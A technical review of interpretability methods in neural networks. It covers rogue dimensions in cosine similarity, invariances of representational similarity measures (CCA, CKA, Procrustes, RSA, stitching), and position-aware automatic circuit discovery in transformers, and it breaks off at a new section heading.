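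*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) provides evidence that the choice of axes is mostly arbitrary. Oskin inserted a fixed random rotation partway through models of GPT-2 Small's size, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. Oskin also used the unembeddings of two ordinary models trained from different seeds to align them. The two models' directions for intermediate concepts were nearly at right angles to each other, as unrelated directions would be. These results do not rule out the slight preference that de Varda and colleagues measured, since their comparison was designed to detect small differences.

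The residual stream has special directions that need not be coordinate axes. The unembedding reads one direction for each token. Oskin tested whether these directions matter by rotating the value vectors in attention 10 degrees toward them. This raised the loss 64 times as much as an equal rotation in a random direction. The difference nearly disappeared when each position kept its own value vector instead of averaging over positions. Oskin concludes that attention keeps its averaging away from the directions that encode the prediction.

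### Rogue dimensions and cosine similarity

Oversized coordinates also distort cosine similarity, a common way of comparing activations. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so a single large coordinate can determine the result. For example, the vectors (10, 1, −1) and (10, −1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but removing the first coordinate changes it to −1.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this effect in four language models with 768 coordinates per activation. They sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and calculated how much each coordinate contributed to the average similarity. They called the dominant coordinates rogue dimensions, removed one or three of them, and checked how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining coordinates explained.

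| Model and layer | Share of average similarity from the largest coordinate | Variation explained after removing one | After removing three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | over 99% | 12% | 15% |

In BERT, removing one of the 768 coordinates almost completely changed which pairs of tokens looked similar. Rogue dimensions like this one responded especially strongly to periods and to the first position in the text.

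Timkey and van Schijndel then set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions often affected predictions more than ordinary ones did, but far less than their share of the similarity would suggest. Cosine similarity therefore has too little invariance, because it is more sensitive to these coordinates than the models' predictions are.

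This test may underestimate what the coordinates do. Timkey and van Schijndel removed them by setting their LayerNorm gain and offset to zero, but LayerNorm applies the gain and offset after dividing the activation by its overall size. A large coordinate therefore still shrank the others. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that the purpose of outliers is this rescaling, and that transformers need it in training. *S2D* (2026) argues instead that the extreme sizes are mostly a by-product of the optimizer. The models that Kaul and colleagues trained without outliers show that huge coordinates aren't necessary for good performance, but an ordinary model may still have learned to use them.

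A simple correction is to standardize each coordinate by subtracting its mean over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation. In nearly all layers of the four models, this brought cosine similarity closer to people's judgments of which words are similar. The late layers, which had seemed to lose information about word meaning, then matched those judgments about as well as the middle layers did. The correction works because the distortion comes from particular coordinates. Cosine similarity is invariant under rotation, so rotating the activations would leave the distortion in place but spread its source over all 768 coordinates, and standardizing each coordinate would no longer isolate that source.

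Later models still have oversized coordinates. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* found coordinates that stay large across most tokens in Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 models. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) found that the weights show them too. In LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 1512 stands out in the attention output matrices of all 32 layers. The effect on similarity also persists. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found rogue dimensions in the speech model wav2vec2, where random pairs of activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.46. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) found that measures that limit the influence of a few coordinates, such as rank comparisons, did better than cosine similarity on text-embedding models whose vectors crowd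 together.

### Two ways to misread the axes

The top texts for a single residual coordinate may well share a theme, but Szegedy and colleagues also found common themes for random directions. A shared theme alone is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the coordinate as a unit. A fairer test compares the coordinate with random directions analyzed in the same way. For the residual stream, the results of de Varda and colleagues suggest that the coordinate will usually do slightly better than random directions.

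The opposite mistake is to use a tool that ignores rotation where the axes matter. Similarity measures based only on distances or angles cannot detect any of the differences that de Varda and colleagues found. For example, in every model they tested, linear probes trained to predict linguistic properties had weights concentrated on fewer coordinates with the original axes than with rotated ones.

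Assuming that axes are arbitrary is riskier for feed-forward neurons, because the architecture makes their axes special. SAEs, for example, give no preference to individual neurons, even where neurons are good units of analysis. De Varda and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Arora and colleagues in which circuits traced through feed-forward neurons were as sparse as circuits built from SAE latents. In such cases, a researcher who makes this assumption may train a large dictionary to find units that the network already had.

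## When do two networks represent the same thing?

Two networks trained from different random seeds can learn the same features but store them in different coordinates, so comparing coordinate 1512 of one with coordinate 1512 of the other is usually meaningless. To compare the networks, a researcher must decide which differences between their activations to ignore, and every similarity measure builds such a decision into its formula. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) describes the whole debate about these measures as a debate about invariance, because there is no outside standard for a good score. A measure that ignores too much can give every network the same score, while one that ignores too little can give a score near zero to two networks that compute the same function.

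### Four ways to compare activations

The researcher runs the same n inputs through both networks and records the activations of one layer in each. This gives two matrices, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The researcher then subtracts each column's average from its entries.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages all the correlations or their squares. Two variants are meant to reduce the influence of noise. SVCCA first discards the directions in which the activations vary least, and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the activations.

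Linear CKA, which Han used as a training target, has the formula

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It equals the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the two networks' tables of inner products between inputs.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates or reflects X to fit Y as closely as possible and measures the squared distance that remains. The result is ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes.

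Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, computes the distance between every pair of inputs within each network and then correlates the two lists of distances. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes a version in which only the order of the distances matters. Other versions use inner products or correlations instead of distances.

| Measure | Ignores any invertible linear map | Ignores rotation | Ignores rescaling of the whole activation |
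|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear CKA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Procrustes | No | Yes | Only if X and Y are first scaled to equal size |
| RSA | No | Yes, with Euclidean distances | Yes |

Suppose two networks represent four inputs with two neurons each:

| Input | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (1, 10) |
| 2 | (10, −1) | (1, −10) |
| 3 | (−10, 1) | (−1, 10) |
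| 4 | (−10, −1) | (−1, −10) |

Dividing the first coordinate by 10 and multiplying the second by 10 turns X into Y, so CCA gives a perfect score of 1. CKA gives 0.02, because input 1 is close to input 2 in network X but close to input 3 in network Y. With both matrices scaled to size 1, the Procrustes distance is 1.60 out of a possible 2. RSA gives −0.49 with an ordinary correlation of the distances and 0.5 with a rank correlation, so even the sign of the result can depend on the type of correlation.

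A linear layer that reads these activations could undo the rescaling, which is an argument for CCA. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) argues that the relative variance along different directions still matters. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which a layer's inputs vary most, so rescaling them changes what the network learns. Networks trained from different seeds also tend to agree on their highest-variance directions, and CCA discards this agreement.

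### When a layer has more units than there are inputs

Kornblith and colleagues also proved that a measure can be useless if it ignores every invertible linear map. Let s(X, Z) be any measure that satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible matrix A. Suppose X and Y each have n rows and p columns, with p at least n, and both have rank n, meaning that no input's activation is a weighted sum of the others. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z, so the measure cannot distinguish X from Y.

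If p equals n, then X and Y are invertible square matrices. The matrix A = X⁻¹Y is therefore invertible too, and XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

If p is larger than n, add p − n rows to X, at right angles to its existing rows, to get an invertible square matrix X′. Do the same for Y to get Y′. With A = X′⁻¹Y′, the first n rows of the equation X′A = Y′ are again XA = Y. Every full-rank representation therefore gets the same score against any Z, whatever the networks have learned. (Subtracting the column averages lowers the highest possible rank to n − 1, so the problem then starts with one unit fewer.)

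For example, suppose one network represents a cat as (1, 0, 0), a dog as (1, 0.1, 0) and a truck as (0, 0, 1), while another swaps the vectors for the dog and the truck. The first network gives cats and dogs nearly identical vectors, and the second does the same for cats and trucks. An invertible linear map still turns one set of vectors into the other, by stretching the small difference between cat and dog to about 14 times its length. With thousands of inputs and only three neurons, such a map would usually not exist, and failing to find one would be evidence that the networks represent the inputs differently.

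The obvious remedy is to use more test inputs, but Kornblith and colleagues point out that some image networks have more neurons in a layer than images in their training set.

### Finding the matching layer

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design but different random seeds. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted how often it was the layer at the same depth. They also ran the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, with transformer activations taken after each block's output joins the residual stream:

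| Measure | Image classifiers | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |

On the image classifiers, CCA did about as well as guessing, and CKA was almost perfect. On the transformers, CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points where Kornblith and colleagues took activations. The ratio of inputs to neurons may explain the reversal. Kornblith and colleagues compared the transformers on 75,804 tokens, far more than the number of units in a transformer layer. The first layer of the image classifier has over 16,000 units for 50,000 training images.

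CCA is invariant to rescaling of individual coordinates, so its accuracy was necessarily the same, 87.8 percent, before and after the model multiplied each coordinate by its LayerNorm gain. Linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6 to 95.6 percent, so the learned gains evidently carry information that distinguishes the layers.

This test assumes that layers at the same depth do the same job. That is plausible for networks with the same design, but it means a measure scores well by matching what researchers already expect. Kornblith and colleagues checked CKA more directly on a network eight times as deep as their standard one. More than half of its layers were very similar to the last layer according to CKA. Classifiers trained on each layer's activations supported this result, because their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

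### Do the scores track what a network can do?

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) requires a similarity measure to be sensitive to changes that affect a network's abilities and not to changes that don't. It begins with two simple tests on BERT, a 12-layer transformer language model.

The first test compared models that differed only in their random seed. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model. CKA and Procrustes distance did better, although Procrustes could only distinguish layers that were four or five apart.

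In the second, they deleted principal components from the last layer's activations, starting with the directions of least variation. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between networks trained from two different seeds. They also trained linear probes to tell positive from negative movie reviews, where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

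| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 80% → 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 80% → 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 80% → 63% |

CKA reacts so late because it weights each direction by its variance. Suppose activations vary along four directions with standard deviations of 10, 1, 1 and 1. Deleting the three small directions lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.99985, even if the probe depends entirely on them. The oversized coordinates that distort cosine similarity should distort CKA in the same way if they vary between inputs, but subtracting each coordinate's average would remove a constant offset.

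Ding and colleagues then built larger benchmarks. In each, they took the model or layer with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference, and measured how far every other one differed from it in accuracy and in activations. A good measure should rank the others in roughly the order of their accuracy differences. The table gives some of the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| What varied | Ability | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
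|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Probe for whether a text answers a question | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Unusual sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
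| Seed of an image classifier | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The missing entry is an example of the limitation that Kornblith and colleagues proved, because the image classifier had more neurons than Ding and colleagues had test images. No measure was best in every case, but Procrustes distance was always close to the best.

The third row also changes how the first simple test should be interpreted. The 100 models in that benchmark shared the same pretraining and differed only in their fine-tuning seed, but their accuracy on the unusual sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. All three measures detected part of this difference from activations on ordinary sentences. PWCCA's sensitivity to the random seed, which had looked like a flaw, was therefore partly sensitivity to real differences in behavior. In the last three rows, none of the measures is much help in predicting which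 models will fail on unfamiliar inputs.

### Joining one network to another

A more direct test, called stitching, is to let one network use the other's activations. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) ran an input through the first half of one image classifier, passed the activation through a linear map plus an offset, and fed the result into the second half of another classifier. They trained only this map. The two networks had the same design but different seeds.

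Stitching worked at nearly every layer with a map trained to make the combined network reproduce the second network's outputs. Even in the worst case, after the first layer of a ResNet-20, the combined network reached 80 percent of the second network's accuracy. With a map chosen instead to bring the two sets of activations as close together as possible, accuracy collapsed at several layers. A map can bring activations close together and still fail, because the remaining errors may lie in the directions that the later layers depend on.

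CKA was also a poor guide to whether a join worked. In one experiment, Csiszárik and colleagues started from the closest-fitting map and trained it for performance. As the combined network improved, the CKA between the transformed activations and the second network's own activations fell. In another experiment, they stitched a network to itself with a map that initially changed nothing, then trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no change in accuracy, whereas ordinary joins between different networks had an average CKA of 0.92 for ResNets and 0.88 for a simpler design.

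High CKA does not guarantee that a join works. CKA is invariant to rotation, so rotating the output of a working join leaves CKA unchanged but will usually break the join. Han's retrained language model, which was useless despite its high CKA, is consistent with this.

Stitching allows any linear map, so it ignores the same differences as CCA, but having too few inputs is less of a problem because researchers can test the join on new data. A successful join shows that a linear map can extract what the second network's later layers need from the first network's activations, but not that both networks use the information in the same way. Csiszárik and colleagues even joined networks trained on images of everyday objects to networks trained on images of celebrity faces, with a surprisingly small loss in some cases. A failed join is also weak evidence, since training sometimes gets stuck on a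 poor map when a better one exists.

### Measures that ignore only what a ReLU layer ignores

Godfrey and colleagues restricted the stitching map to reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors, the changes that weights after a ReLU can undo. They joined 32 pairs of image classifiers, each about 91 percent accurate, and stitching at most layers lowered accuracy by less than about 10 percentage points. An unrestricted linear map lowered it less. Most of the agreement between two such networks can therefore be described by matching individual neurons, but reordering and rescaling one network's neurons does not fully reproduce the other's.

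They also designed two similarity measures with the same restriction. Their version of Procrustes distance uses the best reordering and rescaling instead of the best rotation. Their version of CKA replaces the inner product of two activations, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …, with the largest of these terms. For the activation (1, 1) compared with itself, the inner product is 2 and the largest term is 1. Rotating the activation by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 0), which leaves the inner product at 2 but raises the largest term from 1 to 2.

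This stricter measure suits some layers better than others. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the *Network Dissection* test, which counts the units that match human concepts, on image classifiers with and without a ReLU after the residual addition. Rotating the activations reduced the number of matches only where a ReLU followed. Without the ReLU, a measure that ignores rotation discards less relevant information.

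### The same function with a different score

CKA and RSA can also have too little invariance. According to *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Davari and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could push CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) explain how two networks with one hidden layer can compute the same function but represent inputs differently. They cataloged the known ways to change such a network's weights without changing its function, and proved that these affect the hidden activations only by adding neurons that cancel out or that the output layer ignores, duplicating neurons, or rescaling them. Each changes the table of inner products between inputs' hidden activations, which CKA and many versions of RSA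 rely on.

Theiss and colleagues use the example of XOR, the task of outputting 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Networks with two ReLU neurons learned two kinds of solution, which agree on the task but compute different functions elsewhere, and their tables were nearly uncorrelated. Theiss and colleagues then modified one solution by adding a neuron with no outgoing weight, duplicating it and rescaling the copies. This left the function unchanged but moved the table toward that of the other solution. They thus obtained networks with the same function and nearly uncorrelated tables, as well as networks with different functions and highly correlated tables.

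Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, show that duplication alone can drive CKA to zero. Start with a network that has two hidden neurons whose responses are uncorrelated and vary equally. Network A has M copies of the first neuron and one of the second, and network B has one of the first and M of the second. Each divides the duplicated neuron's outgoing weights by M, so both compute the original function. Their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1):

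| Copies (M) | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

The last row matches the example with four inputs, because 100 copies of a neuron affect the inner products as much as one neuron with activations 10 times larger. A linear regression still predicts each network's activations perfectly from the other's. The CKA variant of Godfrey and colleagues would also be unaffected, since repeating a term doesn't change the largest one.

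To correct RSA and CKA, Yamins and Nayebi first reduce each network to a minimal form by merging duplicates and removing neurons whose contributions cancel. They then rescale the remaining neurons' responses to length 1 and average their contributions. If the m remaining neurons have response vectors f₁, …, fₘ across the inputs, the corrected table is

R = (1/m) Σ fⱼfⱼᵀ / ‖fⱼ‖².

Networks A and B now have identical tables, so their corrected CKA is 1. But this formula counts a neuron that barely affects the output as much as one that dominates it. A second version therefore scales each neuron's contribution by the strength of its outgoing weights relative to the difficulty of producing its response, but the result then depends on how the researcher defines that difficulty.

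The correction is a mathematical proposal that Yamins and Nayebi did not test on trained networks. Real networks seldom contain exact duplicates, and it is unclear how large the distortion usually is. Training may limit the distortion. Theiss and colleagues proved that among the versions of a network related by their symmetries, those with the smallest weights or activations all share one table, in which each neuron counts according to its contribution to the output. Common training methods favor small weights but may not reach this minimum.

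Symmetries in the inputs can also change the table. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows this with four ReLU neurons that encode a direction on a circle and have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. If the preferred directions line up with the four test directions, each test direction activates one neuron, and the inner product between different test directions is 0. If all the preferred directions are turned by 45 degrees, each test direction activates two neurons at 0.71, so neighboring test directions have an inner product of 0.5. A linear readout recovers the direction perfectly in both cases. But if horizontal and vertical have a special meaning in the task, the difference may be exactly what the researcher wants to measure.

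### Claims that models converge or resemble brains

Researchers often use CKA and RSA scores to argue that different models converge on the same representation, or that a model resembles a brain. These scores are weak evidence either way, because two systems that differ only in how many copies of each feature they contain can score low, and networks with different functions can score high.

Yamins and Nayebi argue that convergence is probably inevitable for minimal networks that solve hard tasks. They prove that if linear maps relate two networks' activations exactly at two adjacent layers, and the task uses every neuron, then the neurons must match one to one, though their order and, for ReLUs, their scale may differ. Otherwise the kinks of the ReLUs would fall in different places, and no linear map could relate the next layer's activations exactly. In transformers, the result covers the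 attention and feed-forward blocks but not the residual stream. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the networks are minimal, since trained networks usually have more neurons than they need. Yamins and Nayebi leave to future work whether the assumption holds for real networks and brains.

Brain recordings add a further difficulty because neurons with similar responses often lie close together. An electrode array that covers one patch of cortex therefore records many near-copies of the same features. Suppose a brain area has K patches that contribute equally to the table, each in a completely different way. The similarity between the whole area and a recording from one patch is then 1/√K, or 0.5 for four patches, even though both come from the same brain. Recording more neurons from that patch doesn't help, and the proposed correction cannot restore features that the electrodes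 missed.

Yamins and Nayebi therefore expect linear regression to predict behavior better than RSA or CKA when all the models perform well. They acknowledge that RSA and CKA tracked behavior better than regression in a 2024 comparison by Bo and colleagues. They attribute this to the many models with random filters and poor performance in that comparison, but they have not yet tested their prediction on high-performing models.

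## Does a component do the same job at every position?

A transformer runs the same attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with the same weights, on every token of a text. Automatic methods for finding circuits usually also treat each connection between components as equally relevant at every token. But the same weights can do different jobs on different tokens. If they do, these methods are too invariant, because they don't account for where in the text a component matters.

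Researchers who traced circuits by hand could avoid assuming that a component does the same job at every position. Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John met, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their analysis distinguishes five token roles, including the indirect object, the subject's first and second mentions, and the last token. Later researchers stopped distinguishing between positions when they automated the search.

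### How automatic circuit discovery works

*Query Circuits* (2025) describes the usual setup, which treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge connects one node to a later node that reads its output. A typical search for a circuit has four steps:

1. Collect prompts for one task, and pair each with a counterfactual prompt that lacks the information needed for the answer. Choose a score M for the output, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
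2. For each edge, replace the value it carries with the value from the counterfactual prompt, and record the change in M.
3. Average each edge's effect over all the prompts, rank the edges by the size of the average, and keep the top ones.
4. Replace the values on all the other edges, and check how closely the remaining circuit reproduces the full model's behavior. Researchers call this the circuit's faithfulness.

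The second step is expensive. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the number of runs grows with the number of prompts times the number of components to patch. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, count 11,467 edges in Pythia-160M, so testing each one on 500 prompts would take 5.7 million runs. Edge attribution patching therefore applies the gradient estimate of attribution patching to edges. For an edge from node u to node v,

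effect ≈ (zᵤ* − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM,

where zᵤ and zᵤ* are u's outputs on the original and counterfactual prompts, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of M with respect to v's input.

Another method, ACDC, patches edges one after another and permanently removes each edge whose replacement changes the output by less than a chosen threshold.

### Where position drops out

In a prompt with five tokens, the model uses each edge five times, and the formula gives a separate effect for each token. The standard procedure adds these effects and makes one decision for the whole edge. (SAEs make a related assumption when they read every token's activation in the same way.) The sum stays the same however the effects are distributed over the tokens. The following example has three edges:

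| Edge | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Sum | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Ranking the edges by the sum of their effects across tokens gives C, B, A, and ranking them by their largest effect gives A, B, C. A researcher who keeps the top two edges by sum will miss A, because its large effects at tokens 1 and 2 nearly cancel, and will keep C, although its effect at any one token is small. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) calls the first error cancellation and the second overestimation.

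The resulting circuit contains B and C at all five tokens, which makes ten token-specific edges, four of which have no effect. If a circuit could include an edge at only some tokens, it could cover the three largest effects with three edges: A at tokens 1 and 2, and B at token 5.

If the gradient estimates are accurate, the sum still gives the effect of replacing an edge at all tokens at once. Replacing A everywhere would change M by only about 1, and replacing C everywhere would change it by 10. But it would be wrong to conclude that A does almost nothing, because it pushes the output in opposite directions at two tokens.

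*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) scores neurons only at the last token of the prompt. This prevents effects at different tokens from cancelling, but the score omits anything a neuron contributes at earlier tokens.

### How much the ranking changes

Haklay and colleagues measured both errors on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. As a reference, they ranked the edges by the sum of their absolute effects over all tokens and prompts, which rules out cancellation. To measure cancellation, they compared this with a ranking that adds the signed effects within each prompt before taking absolute values. To measure overestimation, they compared it with a ranking that uses only the largest absolute effect in each prompt. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the prompts. The table shows what percentage of the top edges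 in one ranking were missing from the other:

| Edges compared | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1 | 3.9 | 17.5 | 3.6 |
| Top 5% | 13.4 | 2.4 | 14.6 | 2.1 |
| Top 10% | 12.1 | 2.3 | 12.4 | 2.2 |

About one in six of the edges ranked most important therefore depends on how the researcher combines positions. The comparison does not show which ranking describes the model better. Taking only the largest effect, for instance, would undervalue an edge that matters at many tokens.

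### Circuits that include positions

To test whether distinguishing positions produces better circuits, Haklay and colleagues developed a version of edge attribution patching that scores each edge separately at each token. It also scores edges between tokens, which the standard formula does not cover. An attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vectors of the tokens up to that point, and uses the results to weight their value vectors. The new method replaces one query, key or value with its counterfactual version, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient. Treating positions separately makes the graph much larger, with an average of about 590,000 edges for the indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 Small and about 26 million in Llama 3 8B.

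They first tested the method on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. In the counterfactual prompts, the start year ends in 01, so almost any two-digit ending is correct. All the prompts have the same number of tokens, and each position has the same role in every prompt, so the scores at each position can be averaged across prompts. The position-aware circuits were about as faithful as the position-free ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

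Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted. The prompts have twelve tokens, and a position-free circuit must include each edge at all of them. An edge that matters at only one token therefore adds twelve edges to a position-free circuit but one to a position-aware circuit, even if both methods pick the same components. The smaller circuit is still more informative, because it specifies where each component matters.

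### Schemas for prompts of different lengths

In most datasets, the fifth token does not have the same role in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues handle this with a schema, which divides every prompt into labeled spans that always come in the same order. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject span, although they differ in length. The method scores edges between tokens, adds up the scores of all edges that connect the same two spans, and averages the totals over the prompts. It then builds a circuit whose positions are spans. To test this circuit on a prompt, the method replaces each edge between two spans with all the edges between their tokens.

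Circuits built with schemas also reached high faithfulness on the indirect-object task at much smaller sizes than position-free circuits did, in both GPT-2 Small and Llama 3 8B. The same was true in Llama 3 8B on a gender-bias test, where the model decides which of two professions a pronoun refers to.

Scores are still summed within each span, so cancellation and overestimation can recur there on a smaller scale, and the choice of spans matters. Haklay and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write schemas. For the Greater-Than task, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span, whereas a human-designed schema separated the first two digits from the last two. Claude's schema produced less faithful small circuits than the human one, but more faithful larger ones. When the researchers also told Claude which tokens most influenced the model under study, it made the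 same separation, and its schemas worked about as well as the human ones.

The fixed order of the spans is a more serious restriction. The indirect object comes before the subject in "When Mary and John met, John gave a drink to" but after it in "When John and Mary met, John gave a drink to", so Haklay and colleagues had to split these prompts into two datasets with separate schemas. A single schema would have put both names in one span, mixing the effects that the method is supposed to separate.

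### Does the circuit change with the position of the answer?

Averaging over prompts can also hide a dependence on position. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used prompts that list objects in lettered boxes, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and then ask what one box contains. They searched for a separate circuit for each position of the requested object in the list, using ordinary edges without token positions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 (where 1 matches the full model) on prompts about the first object, but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. The further apart two positions were, the fewer edges their circuits shared.

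A single search on a mixed dataset might not reveal such a difference. Rai and colleagues combined prompts about boxes with addition problems, for which Llama 3.1 8B uses a largely different circuit. The search returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.70 on boxes and 0.92 on addition. Separate searches had given 0.60 and 0.92, so the scores alone could not show that the circuit combined two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their individual edge scores before averaging, then finding a circuit for each group.

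However, two circuits can have different edges and still work the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits with ACDC in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five words again, and the model had to predict the target. They ran separate searches for four levels of word frequency and for a mixture of them. In the largest model, circuits for different frequencies shared 37 percent of their combined edges, but circuits from repeated searches at the same frequency shared only 38 percent.

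They then started with the edges that all the circuits shared and added those found at only one frequency. Across the models, the added edges improved accuracy at other frequencies by 81 to 97 percent as much as at the frequency where the search had found them. The circuits therefore differed mostly because of the search. This doesn't contradict Rai and colleagues, who also tested circuits on each other's prompts and found large losses in some cases.

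### What the frequency study can say about position

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that their search either kept an edge at all tokens or removed it at all of them. If the model used an edge at one token for rare words and at another for common words, a circuit found on rare words would keep the edge at both tokens, so it could also work on common words even though the model processes the two differently. They also found that keeping extra edges can make a circuit look much better than it is. When they kept all outgoing edges of each selected component instead of only the selected edges, the accuracy of the shared core rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Keeping an edge at unneeded tokens might have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

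They recomputed attribution scores separately for each token. Summing the signed scores over tokens canceled 7 to 13 percent of their total magnitude. They also compared how the scores of edges shared by two circuits were distributed over the tokens. The average cosine similarity was 0.981 to 0.995 for circuits from the same frequency and 0.978 to 0.990 for circuits from different frequencies. The difference is statistically clear but tiny, equivalent to moving one or two percent of the total score to other tokens.

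This check covers only the last five tokens, because the original and counterfactual prompts were identical before them and every earlier score was therefore exactly zero. The model must still do some of its work at those earlier tokens, such as recording which word came before the target. The researchers also did not repeat the ACDC search with a separate decision for each token, or test whether position-specific circuits transfer between frequencies. Their check makes large differences between positions unlikely for the last five tokens of this task, but it doesn't show that position is unimportant in general.

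### When the relevant positions move

Fixing positions can also mislead. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to count characters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should output 8, the number of times "v" occurs before the vertical bar. They found that the "v" after the bar attends to the earlier occurrences of "v" and collects the count, which the colon then copies in the next layer. The relevant tokens are those that match the target character, and their positions change from string to string.

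In "vvz|v:" the characters that match the one after the bar are at positions 1 and 2, and in "zzv|v:" the matching character is at position 3. If each matching character has an effect of 1 and the others have none, averaging the two prompts position by position gives 0.5 at all three positions. This looks as if every character has half the effect, although in each prompt a character has either the full effect or none. A schema doesn't help, because matching and non-matching characters have no fixed order. The only span that would fit all the strings is everything before the bar, and it would again add the effects of matching and non-matching characters together.

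Huang and colleagues describe two unsatisfactory options. A single circuit for all strings would connect every input position to one node and leave the computation inside that node unexplained. A separate circuit for each string would show which characters matter, but finding them all takes a lot of computation, and someone would still have to work out the rule that produces the circuits.

Positions were still useful for analyzing the colon and the character after the bar, which have fixed roles in every string even though their distance from the start varies. Huang and colleagues changed one character before the bar and patched the resulting activations into the original run. Patching the first-layer attention output at the character after the bar accounted for the whole change in the answer, and then patching the second-layer output at the colon added almost nothing. Patching the colon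 first also accounted for the whole change, which confirms that the count passes from the character after the bar to the colon.

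## Can each token's activation be read on its own?

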